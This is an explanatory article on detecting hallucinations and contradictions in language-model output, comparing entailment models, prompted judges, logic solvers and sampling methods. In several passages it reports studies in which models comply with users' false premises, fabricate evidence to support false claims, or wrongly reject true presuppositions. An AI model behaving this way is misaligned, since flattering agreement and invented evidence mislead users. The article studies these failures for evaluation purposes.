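The owner asserted that the bakery opened in 2019 and has 12 staff, 3 of them part-time. The request for a leaflet is not an assertion, because a request is neither true nor false. But requests and questions can contain assertions. An owner who writes "mention that we close on Sundays" has also asserted that the bakery closes on Sundays. One who asks "How should we celebrate our tenth birthday in 2029?" has implied that it opened in 2019. Linguists call something a question takes for granted a presupposition, and it belongs on the list too.

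Suppose the model's second draft reads, "Founded in 2016, this family bakery has more than ten staff, eight of them full-time. Its cardamom buns won a prize in 2022." Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "eight of them full-time" becomes "the bakery has eight full-time staff".

| Claim in the second draft | What the message gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery opened in 2016 | 2019 | Contradiction, so report it |
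| A family runs it | Nothing | Neutral |
| It has more than ten staff | 12 staff | Entailment |
| It has eight full-time staff | 12 − 3 = 9 | Contradiction, so report it |
| Its buns won a prize in 2022 | Nothing | Neutral |

A checker can easily miss the error in the number of full-time staff, eight, if it takes the assertions one at a time. Eight is compatible with a total of 12, since the other four could be part-time, and with 3 part-timers, since the total could be 11. Only the two assertions together rule it out. The verdict again depends on the assumption that all the other staff are full-time. A careful checker would state this assumption so that the owner can correct it.

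Recognizing a contradiction sometimes also takes general knowledge. The message doesn't mention prizes, so a claim that the bakery won one in 2022 is neutral. A claim that it won one in 2018 would contradict the message, because a bakery can't win a prize before it opens.

### Why neutral claims go unreported

A leaflet that only repeated the owner's message would be useless, so the model has to add something, and most of what it adds will be neutral. Users also tend to write much less than they get back. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) reports on 400 annotated real conversations from 2023, each with two questions and two responses. The questions averaged 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and the responses 134. A checker who flagged every claim that the question didn't support would flag most of what the models wrote.

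Some checking systems therefore label contradicted claims separately from claims that merely lack evidence. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) do this in *VISTA*, comparing each claim in a dialogue with trusted sources and the earlier turns. They found that including the earlier turns made contradictions substantially easier to detect.

A check that leaves neutral claims alone misses the invented prize. Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 251 of their 800 responses. They classed 157 of these as conflicts with facts and only 85 as conflicts with the user's input, so even a perfect comparison with the message would have missed most of them. The 85 probably overstates what such a comparison could find, because the label also covered responses that didn't address the question. For example, one user asked how to make amphetamine, and the model described the drug instead. That response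 conflicted with the request but didn't contradict the user, who hadn't made any claims.

### Contradictions that are not hallucinations

If a user asks for a leaflet that calls Bergen the capital of Norway and the model writes "Oslo is the capital", the output contradicts the message but is true. A good model should correct a user's false premise, but a mechanical comparison of the two texts would report the correction as an error.

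Users also write things they don't mean as fact. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) contains a rubric for checking whether a simulated user's messages fit a written profile of that user. If the profile gives the user's job as civil engineer, the phrase "in my role as a chef" is a contradiction, but "imagine I were a chef" is not. The rubric also exempts role-play in creative writing, questions about other people, and opinions. It labels ambiguous wording "unclear".

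A check on the model's output needs similar exemptions, because some requests call for a contradiction. The owner may ask for a ghost story that replaces the bakery's real opening year with 1702, or for the best case against opening on Sundays, even though the owner wants to open then.

Even a fictional story can contradict facts established in its scenario. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, requires models not to contradict scenario assumptions established earlier. If the ghost story moves the bakery's founding from 1702 to 1802, it contradicts a date the model should have kept, even though the bakery was founded in neither year. The checker should compare the story with the owner's scenario and ignore the real dates.

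Users also update what they've said. The owner may first write that the bakery has 12 staff and later add "make that 14, we've just hired two more". A leaflet that then says 14 is correct, even though it contradicts the first message. The checker has to replace the old figure before comparing the leaflet with it. This requires some judgement, because "We're 14 in summer" would add a second figure for part of the year rather than replace the 12.

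Finally, a message can contradict itself. If the owner writes that the bakery opened in 2019 and celebrated its tenth birthday in 2024, any opening year in the leaflet will conflict with at least one of those statements. In formal logic, every statement follows from contradictory premises, so a mechanical checker could prove that the message both supports and contradicts any claim. The checker should therefore first compare the user's assertions with each other and ask the user about any conflict.

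Not every model detects such conflicts. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested ten models on 380 contradictory sets of relations between objects on an imaginary map. The models had to work out how two objects were related or point out that the relations were inconsistent. GPT-4o detected the inconsistency in 15% of cases, DeepSeek-V3 in 38%, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, in 99%.

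### When the model agrees with a mistaken user

A model that repeats a user's false statement passes the check. If the owner calls Bergen the capital and the leaflet does the same, the message entails the claim, so the check finds no contradiction.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, measured how often models go along with a user's false claims. They wrote 300 false premises and gave each to eight models, both on its own and as part of an ordinary work task that specified the output and discouraged unsolicited comments. A judge classified each response as correcting the claim or complying with the request.

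When given the claim alone, GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the 300 premises. When the same 289 appeared in tasks, it complied with 259 and corrected 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 92 of the 297 it had corrected in isolation, and Qwen3.5-Plus with 57 of 296. Across the eight models, the share of previously corrected premises that a model complied with ranged from 19% to 90%.

These rates probably exceed the risk in any single request. Each premise had up to ten task versions, and the median number of attempts before a model complied was between one and four. This suggests that a premise counted against a model as soon as one version succeeded. The instruction not to comment also made models less likely to correct the premise. Even so, on GPT-5.1's 289 premises, a checker who treats every contradiction as a hallucination would pass the 259 responses that accepted a falsehood and flag the 30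 that corrected one.

Models agree more with users who sound more certain. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and turned each into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. With reasoning on, the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the request was most forceful. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but it also made the models take sides more often, so their wrong answers were more likely to support the false belief.

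The researchers read 240 responses in which reasoning models had supported false claims. In about 12% of them, the model had fabricated evidence, almost always because the user had asked for evidence-based writing. An invented study that supports the user's claim doesn't contradict the message either, so the check misses both the original falsehood and the fabrication.

### Deciding which side is wrong

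If the output contradicts the user's message, at least one of them is false, and both may be. Comparing the two doesn't show which is false, so finding out requires other knowledge.

This step is often easy to miss in experiments on false premises, because the researchers already know which premises are false. Sathyanathan and colleagues had their judge label only whether a response agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or stayed neutral. The judge did this well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.93 against the majority verdicts of three human annotators. But the datasets already specified which claims were true. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) goes further by giving the judge the false presupposition and the correct information along with the question and the response, so the judge only has to check whether the response corrected the mistake.

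Without that help, a checker has to judge the user's assertions as well as the model's claims. Chen and colleagues' results suggest taking each assertion out of the task and asking a model about it separately. The eight models corrected 80% to 99% of the false premises when given them alone. Every premise in that test was false, though, so the results don't show how often the models would "correct" a true one.

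Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested models on both true and false presuppositions. On questions about cancer, Google's Gemini 3 Flash without web search rejected 93 of 100 false presuppositions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. It did better with web search on simple statements built from a database of facts, rejecting 281 of 300 false ones and accepting 229 of 300 true ones. The smaller models mostly rejected true presuppositions even more often. Wang and colleagues attribute the rejection of true presuppositions to fact-checkers that reject whatever they cannot verify, which amounts to treating neutral claims as contradicted.

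The mistake matters because most questions rest on true premises. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a false presupposition in about 13% of them. If 130 of 1,000 premises were false and a checker performed as well as Gemini did with web search, it would correctly reject about 122 of the false premises and wrongly reject about 206 of the 870 true ones. Wang and colleagues found that, on a realistic mix of questions, models gave the best answers overall without any procedure for catching false premises.

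A checker therefore has to consider whether the user or the model is likely to be better informed. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that a model gets 5% of facts wrong whatever the user believes, and that two wrong statements never agree. If the owner gets 1% of the facts about the bakery wrong, the output is wrong in about 84% of contradictions. If users get 13% of facts about the wider world wrong, the output is wrong in only about 29%. A conflict over the bakery's opening year is therefore good evidence of a hallucination, though the owner could have mistyped. If the conflict is over Norway's capital, the contradiction alone doesn't show which side is wrong, and the checker has to rely on its own limited knowledge.

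### Broken instructions are a separate matter

Researchers often count a response that ignores an instruction as a hallucination. If the owner asks for at most 150 words and gets 300, the model has failed, but it hasn't stated anything false. (It would have done so if it had introduced the text as "your 150-word leaflet".)

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats failures to follow instructions as a separate category, alongside facts the model has wrong, facts it lacks, and faulty reasoning. Of its 9,448 test items, 2,442 are about instructions. They cover the length, language and format of a response, and words it must include or avoid. About half concern only length or language. A short program can check many of these requirements, which makes them easier to test than the truth of a claim.

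Models that make fewer knowledge errors don't reliably make fewer instruction errors. Among the 24 models tested, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.26, compared with 0.68 between knowledge errors and reasoning errors. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of knowledge errors, at 13.8%, but its instruction error rate was 15.8%, compared with 12.0% for the older DeepSeek-R1. A single hallucination rate that combined knowledge and instruction errors would be hard to act on, because reducing one kind of error may increase another. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on mathematical reasoning, its mathematics errors fell from 95% to 89%, but its instruction errors rose from 35% to 62% and its knowledge errors from 43% to 67%.

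Some broken instructions are hard for judge models to spot. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with five "decision models", which choose from fixed verdicts and give each a probability instead of writing an explanation. On 2,294 responses that people had labelled as obeying or breaking explicit constraints, GPT-6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 0.79, while the decision models scored between 0.54 and 0.71. One decision model, jev, wrongly flagged 56% of the responses that obeyed the constraints.

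### Small entailment models and prompted judges

An entailment model can do this check. It is a small language model trained only to read two texts and give the probability that the first entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the second. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a system in which a larger model splits the output into claims and an entailment model compares each claim with each passage of a given text. The system looks for the passage that most strongly supports the claim and, separately, for the one that most strongly contradicts it. If no passage does either, it marks the claim as unsupported. The entailment model has only about 5% as many parameters as the model that extracts the claims, so the comparisons take little compute.

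Comparing passages one by one can miss a contradiction that depends on facts from more than one passage. If "12 staff" is in one passage about the bakery and "3 part-timers" is in another, neither contradicts "eight full-time staff" on its own, so the system finds nothing to report. Both facts have to be in the same passage, and even then the small model has to subtract 3 from 12.

Kumar and colleagues also tried an entailment model instead of a prompted judge. They used its verdicts to build a graph that connects the user's requirements, the sentences of evidence and the claims in the answer. A defect is a pattern in the graph, such as a conflict between a claim and a piece of evidence. For each defect, the system lists the sentences and probabilities that produced the verdict, so a person can see what went wrong.

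A prompted judge can do the subtraction, notice that the user asked for a ghost story and keep track of a changed figure if its instructions tell it to. But it costs more, and judges with the same score may make opposite mistakes. Liu, Xue and colleagues also tested their judges on responses that conflicted with a supplied source or went beyond it. GPT-6 Sol and the much cheaper Perplexity Decider both had a balanced accuracy of 0.83, but GPT-6 Sol missed 6% of the faulty responses and wrongly flagged 29% of the good ones, while Perplexity Decider missed 32% and wrongly flagged 3%. Perplexity Decider may be the better choice for a check that should report only clear contradictions, although this test pooled contradictions with claims that the source merely didn't support.

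### Translating the text for a logic solver

The subtraction is easy for a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true. But a solver only takes formulas as input, so a person or a language model must first translate the leaflet into them.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow a company's rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, language models first translate the question and answer for the solver, and this step may contain errors. The guarantee therefore covers only the solver's work, which is sound if the translation is right.

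The customer has to supply a document of rules, such as a staff handbook or a refund policy. Language models turn it into formal rules and a list of variables, which the customer should review. Each variable needs a description, and AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. For example, an employee asking about parental leave may say they have worked somewhere for "2 years", while the rule counts months. If the description doesn't explain how to convert years to months, the system may fail to apply the rule.

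When somebody asks a question, the system treats the facts in it as premises and the answer as claims. Let M be the rules, P the premises and C a claim. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, define the main verdicts as follows:

- Valid, if M ∧ P ⊨ C, so the claim must be true.
- Invalid, if M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C, so the claim must be false.
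- Satisfiable, if neither holds.
- Impossible, if the premises contradict the rules.

The symbol ∧ means "and". The solver's "satisfiable" verdict corresponds to neutral, and "invalid" indicates a contradiction. AWS also uses "impossible" for premises that contradict each other, as with the owner whose dates don't fit.

For the bakery, somebody would have to define the variables *staff*, *partTime* and *fullTime*, and add the rule *fullTime = staff − partTime*. The message gives the premises *staff = 12* and *partTime = 3*, and the second draft gives the claim *fullTime = 8*. The solver would return "invalid". Without the rule, it would return "satisfiable", because nothing would connect the three numbers. The bread prize has no variable, so the system could not check it. This is a lot of preparation for one leaflet, but it may be worthwhile for an airline that answers thousands of questions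 about the same refund policy.

An and colleagues compared the service with other methods on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, running each three times. They made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for instance by negating a correct answer or removing a condition. The table shows how often each method approved an answer. For balanced accuracy, any answer a method did not approve counts as flagged.

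| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations that must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% | 0.57 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% | 0.62 |
| LINC, an earlier logic system | 0.2% | 6.6% | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompt written for this test | 6.3% | 35.4% | 0.65 |
| The same prompt, with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 55.0% | 0.73 |
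| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompt that checks the answer piece by piece | 15.2% | 70.6% | 0.78 |
| MiniCheck, a fact-checking model | 34.9% | 84.4% | 0.75 |

The logic systems have the lowest balanced accuracy. They almost never approve a wrong answer, but they withhold approval from most correct ones. An and colleagues defend this trade-off for banks and hospitals, where a false approval can do harm and a person can review the rest. The two prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave very different results, so some of the gap between methods reflects how strict each one is. All the methods had a policy document to work from, so the test measures how well they compare texts, but not how well they would do with only a user's message.

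Logic has a clearer advantage when an answer depends on several calculations. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a pensioner with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough for a park ticket, and the chatbot answers that it isn't. The solver found that it is, because under the park's rules, buying discounted credits first brings the total to $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both judged the chatbot's answer valid.

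The translation can go wrong in many ways. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) lists wrong quantifiers (such as "some" for "all"), lost negations, misused connectives and omitted premises. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) adds implications written backwards and possibilities written as facts. If the owner writes that the bakery may open on Sundays and the translation drops the "may", the solver will wrongly report a contradiction with a leaflet that gives Sunday as a closing day, even though its proof is valid.

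Some sentences have more than one correct translation. Clark and Katz give the example "Every student read a book", which could mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book, not necessarily the same one. They cite audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. Their system derives the possible readings from a hand-written English grammar and accepts a model's translation only if a solver can show that it is equivalent to one of them. If the system can't complete the comparison, it gives no verdict.

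Amazon instead has several models translate the same text and measures how far they agree. Requiring all three to agree reduced the share of wrong answers approved from 4.8% to 1.8%, but agreement doesn't prove that a translation is right. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) tested a looser rule that picks the translation supported by the largest group of candidates. They used AWS security requirements, such as authenticating all requests to a payment service. Experts judged the chosen translation unsafe in 5 of 20 cases, meaning it could allow something the requirement was supposed to forbid.

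Human review of the rules also helps. An and colleagues tested an airline's refund policy on 62 statements and answers, before and after people corrected the policy's automatic translation into rules. The number of wrong answers approved fell from 2 to 0, and the number of correct answers approved rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. About two-thirds of the test items had been available during the corrections, so the improvement on new questions might be smaller. The reviewers spent several hours on this one policy, partly because its wording was unclear. For example, a delay of at least five hours could qualify for a refund, but it was unclear whether this applied to passengers who took the flight anyway.

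## What does it show when a model contradicts itself?

The leaflet's claims that the bakery is open every day and closed on Sundays can't both be true, but both would be false if the bakery opened on Sundays and closed on Mondays. The contradiction doesn't show where the error is, so a checker with just the leaflet can only mark both claims and ask the owner.

Counting the claims on each side doesn't show which side is right either, because a model generates each sentence to fit the text before it, so one early mistake can produce several later claims that agree with it. If the leaflet also advertised a Sunday brunch and a Sunday discount, three claims would contradict one, but all three could come from the same mistake.

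The checker also has to make sure the claims really conflict. "Open every day in July" and "closed on Sundays in winter" are compatible, and so are a rumour and the correction that follows it. If the checker splits the text into short claims and drops the season, or the words "some guidebooks say", it creates a contradiction that isn't in the text.

### Comparing claims in pairs

Splitting an answer into claims and comparing them in pairs misses contradictions that involve more than two claims. Take an answer in which Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl, and Carl is older than Anna. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't, because Anna would have to be older than herself. Checking every group of three would catch this case, but 20 claims make 1,140 such groups, and the check would still miss a cycle of four people.

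It makes more sense to have a judge or a logic solver check all the claims at once. Models differ greatly at this. On the contradictory map relations, o4-mini detected nearly every inconsistency, while GPT-4o missed most of them.

Comparing pairs also produces false alarms, especially in long answers. An answer with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 claims make 190, and doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If a judge wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of consistent pairs, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 85% of wholly consistent 20-claim answers, because 0.99 to the power of 190 is about 0.15. To flag only 5% of them, it would have to raise no more than one false alarm in about 3,700 pairs. Real mistakes probably cluster, because a judge that misreads one claim may report several conflicts with it, and this would lower the share of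 answers flagged.

Judges that read a whole document also make many mistakes. ContraDoc is a collection of documents that people have annotated for self-contradiction. Each contradictory document contains exactly one sentence at fault, and the contradictions fall into eight types. One type is plain negation, as when Zully donated her kidney in one sentence and never donated it in another. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o caught 78.7% of the contradictory documents and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the consistent ones. The 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 caught 61.2% and wrongly flagged 33.9%. Their balanced accuracies were therefore about 0.75 and 0.64. Both results already include self-consistency, which usually means taking the majority verdict over several runs.

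If only 5% of documents contradicted themselves, about one in eight of GPT-4o's flags would be right. Both models date from 2024, and o4-mini's result on the map relations suggests newer reasoning models would do better.

### Asking the model again

A model often states a fact only once, so a wrong date may not contradict anything else in the answer. Asking the model again produces a second date to compare with the first.

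Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, built a procedure that checks a text sentence by sentence. A small extraction program reduces each sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "he", "was born" and "August 15, 1955". The procedure then removes the object and gives the model the topic, the preceding text and the incomplete fact. The model writes the next sentence, filling the gap from memory. An analysing model, which may be the same one, explains whether the original and new sentences contradict each other, then answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, the procedure prompts the analysing model to rewrite the original sentence without the conflicting detail.

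In one of their examples, ChatGPT wrote that the computer vision researcher William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955, then gave the year as 1960 on a second attempt. Wikipedia gives 1957, so both years were wrong. The rewritten sentence gives only the country of birth.

How much the prompt leaves the model to fill in matters, because a model that rephrases a sentence has little room to contradict it, and one that freely continues the text may write about something else. Mündler and colleagues tried both alternatives and found that their own prompt worked much better.

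They tested four models on 360 encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. The procedure produced a contradiction for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's and 22.9% of those from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, both sentences were false. If the false sentence in the remaining pairs was equally often the old one and the new one, the original sentence was false in about 82% of all the pairs. That is much stronger evidence against the original than logic alone provides, since a contradiction guarantees only that at least one of the two sentences is false. A search might not have supplied the same evidence, because the annotators could not verify 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions from Wikipedia or other online text.

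When ChatGPT checked pairs of its own sentences for contradictions, its precision was 0.84 and its recall was 0.83. Recall here is the share of contradictory pairs detected, so it doesn't count false statements that ChatGPT repeated. Weaker models detected fewer of ChatGPT's contradictions, with Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) detecting 46% and Vicuna 25%.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) presents a simpler procedure that repeats the whole request instead of reconstructing single facts. The checker collects several more answers to the original prompt, measures how well each supports a given sentence of the first answer, and averages the results. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists five ways to measure support: short word sequences, similarity between numerical representations of words, quiz questions that the checker answers from each text, an entailment model,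 and a prompt to a language model.

For example, a biography might give 1987 as the year of a prize. If two of four more biographies also give 1987, one gives 1991 and one mentions no prize, half don't support the sentence. This kind of score counts both the contradiction and the omission, although only the contradiction proves that at least one of the years is wrong.

SelfCheckGPT tested its method on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, with a factuality label for each sentence. The version that prompts a language model was clearly the best, but it needed a lot of computation. Biographies suit the method well, because a birth date or a birthplace has only one right value.

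### Counting meanings

Two answers can be worded differently but mean the same thing, as "Paris" and "France's capital Paris" do. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues therefore group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, *Nature*, 2024).

The procedure asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. It puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of possibilities is:

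H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₘ ln pₘ)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23. The entropy is their sum, about 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if they all had the same meaning, even if all ten were wrong.

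This version needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that uses the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and the two performed about equally well.

The method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, called confabulations. For instance, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C on one occasion and wrongly name G12D on another. The method doesn't help with mistakes that a model has learned from bad training data and makes every time.

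Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691. Showing the model several alternatives and asking whether its answer is true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal signals scored 0.687.

Longer texts need an extra step because two versions of a sentence can differ without disagreeing about any fact. When a model rewrites a sentence of a biography, for example, it may describe the person's family the first time and their profession the second. Farquhar and colleagues tested 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and averaged the entropy over the questions.

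Entropy describes the question rather than any one answer. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, an answer from the largest group and the outlier both get an entropy of 0.90. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate terms: uncertainty for a question, consistency for a set of outputs, and confidence for a single answer. To judge whether one claim is suspect, a checker has to compare it with the other answers, as SelfCheckGPT does.

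### What disagreement proves about the error rate

If a question has exactly one right answer, disagreement sets a minimum for how often the model is wrong. Let e be the probability that an answer is wrong, and d the probability that two answers disagree. Two right answers always agree, so at least one of two disagreeing answers must be wrong. The probability that at least one of two answers is wrong can't exceed e + e. Therefore

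d ≤ 2e, which gives e ≥ d/2.

The minimum is higher if the two answers are independent, as they are when the model starts afresh each time. Both are then right with probability (1 − e)², and the answers agree at least that often:

1 − d ≥ (1 − e)², which gives e ≥ 1 − √(1 − d).

If a model's answers disagree in 36% of pairs, the first formula gives an error rate of at least 0.18, and the second gives at least 1 − √0.64, or 0.20. The error rate is exactly 0.20 if no two wrong answers match.

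Both formulas also work for averages over many questions. The second does because 1 − √(1 − d) rises more steeply as d grows, so the average of the questions' individual minimums is never below the minimum calculated from the average d.

More answers can give a higher minimum error rate. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning, at most one group is right, so at least four of the ten answers are wrong, a minimum of 0.40. If the model always answered in those proportions, d would be 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 0.54, and the formula for independent pairs would give a minimum of only 0.32.

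However, the disagreement rate d doesn't set a maximum for the error rate e. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has d = 0 and e = 1. A model that gives one wrong year 76% of the time and another wrong year 24% of the time is also never right, but its answers disagree in about 36% of pairs. A disagreement rate of 36% is therefore consistent with an error rate of either 20% or 100%.

The calculation also assumes the checker recognises disagreement correctly. Suppose it wrongly reports a disagreement in 10% of the pairs that agree and misses no real disagreements. A measured rate of 0.36 then corresponds to a true rate of about 0.29, and the minimum error rate falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Missed disagreements are less of a problem because they only make the calculated minimum lower than it could be.

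### Disagreement without an error

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a false alarm. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in different groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

A method that counts only contradictions should avoid this mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) includes one such measure. An entailment model estimates the probability that the original answer and each further answer contradict each other, checking in both directions, and the score is 1 minus the average. But this measure is also more likely to miss inventions. If one leaflet says the bakery won a bread prize and the next says it had a royal visit, the claims are compatible even though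 both may be false.

Some questions have several right answers. If a user asks for the name of a Norwegian city and the model answers "Bergen" half the time and "Oslo" the other half, half of all pairs of answers disagree. The formula would put the error rate at 29% or more, although every answer is right. Two good leaflets for the bakery will likewise recommend different sights. To use disagreement as evidence of error, the checker first has to turn the text into questions with only one right answer, such as "In what year did the bakery open?"

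The amount of disagreement also depends on temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word. At a temperature of zero, a model picks the most likely word every time, so repeated answers are practically identical. Suppose a model gives three one-word answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59, although only the temperature has changed. A threshold chosen at one temperature may therefore be wrong at another, and comparing two models' disagreement rates means little unless their temperatures match.

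### Sampling compared with asking a judge

Bouchard and Chauhan compared collecting further answers with asking a judge about the first one. They took 1,000 questions from each of six public test sets and had GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answer each question once and then 15 more times. The judge, either the model that had answered or a different one, read the question and the original answer and replied "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure".

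The table gives the best F1 score for each kind of method on Gemini's answers. Correct answers are the positive class, so the scores measure how well each method identified correct answers rather than errors.

| Test set | Best method comparing 16 answers | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| AI2-ARC (multiple-choice science) | 0.95 | 0.86 |
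| CSQA (multiple-choice common sense) | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| NQ-Open (questions from Google searches) | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| PopQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On SVAMP, a version of semantic entropy had an area under the ROC curve of 0.88, while the best judge had 0.51, barely above chance. But the comparison favoured sampling, because these are the best scores from six measures based on repeated answers and only two judges. The prompt also required only a verdict, which is a serious handicap in arithmetic because the judge can't work through the problem. Bouchard and Chauhan acknowledge that newer judges or other prompts might do better.

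They also combined all the methods in a weighted average, tuning the weights on answers whose correctness they knew. The combination had a clearly higher F1 score than the best single method only on GSM8K, where it reached 0.62.

More recent results suggest that the advantage of sampling depends on the model. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared SelfCheckGPT, using 15 samples, with asking the same model whether its answer was right. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, over four test sets.

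| Model | SelfCheckGPT | Self-judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 66.1 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.5 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6 | 66.1 |

Sampling was far better for the smallest model and made almost no difference for the two largest. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, self-judgment beat sampling for both large models, 64.3 to 50.8 for Llama and 65.1 to 52.2 for Qwen. One likely reason is that multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers, so a model often repeats the same one.

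Mi and colleagues then combined the two kinds of evidence. A model's judgment of its own answer can also be wrong. If the model judges its answer to be right, the answer and the judgment are either both right or both wrong. If it judges its answer to be wrong, exactly one of the two is right. They trained one detector on the model's internal signals while it answered and another on its signals while it judged, and penalised the pair when their predictions broke this rule. With the most successful kind of internal signal, the rule raised average macro-F1 by only 0.9 to 1.5 points. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and reference answers for training.

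*HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) combines evidence available from the text alone. An entailment model scores each of several answers against the question and against the other answers. A classifier uses these scores to label each answer, and the majority label becomes the verdict on the question. The finished system needs no reference answers, but the classifier was trained on labels from a model that had them.

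Its accuracy varied with the model that wrote the answers. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, its balanced accuracy was 0.93 for TinyLlama and 0.80 for Llama 3 8B, but 0.44 for Llama 3 70B, which is worse than chance. On a second collection of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, it reached about 0.70 for Llama 3 70B. Urlana and colleagues also report an average confidence of over 90%, which is the share of the classifier's labels for a question that agree with the majority label. This share can't fall below 50%, and a classifier that called every answer a hallucination would score 100%.

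Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, found semantic entropy almost useless on small models. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each answered 150 questions. Self-evaluation had the highest area under the ROC curve, at 0.688, followed by agreement among five answers, at 0.638. Semantic entropy scored 0.527 and a judge 0.510, but only after Cherif reversed their scores, which would otherwise have done slightly worse than chance, at 0.473 and 0.490.

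Cherif's explanation is that small models converge on common misconceptions when they are wrong and vary more when they are right. The detailed results don't support this well. On questions from TruthfulQA, which target misconceptions, the original entropy scores were slightly better than chance, at about 0.55. On multiple-choice science questions they were much worse than chance, at 0.30, but only 5 of those 200 answers were wrong. The winning method is also hard to interpret. Cherif defines self-evaluation as the model rating its own claims from 1 to 10, but elsewhere credits its success to a measure of similarity between responses.

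### How the labels affect the scores

These comparisons depend on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Many have used ROUGE-L, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 based on the length of the longest series of words it shares, in the same order, with the reference. They commonly count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

The rule can mark a correct answer as a hallucination. If the reference is "Oslo", the answer "The capital of Norway is the city of Oslo" scores only 0.2 because just one of its nine words matches. The rule can also accept a wrong answer. "15 January 1921" scores 0.67 against the reference "15 January 1918" because two of its three words match.

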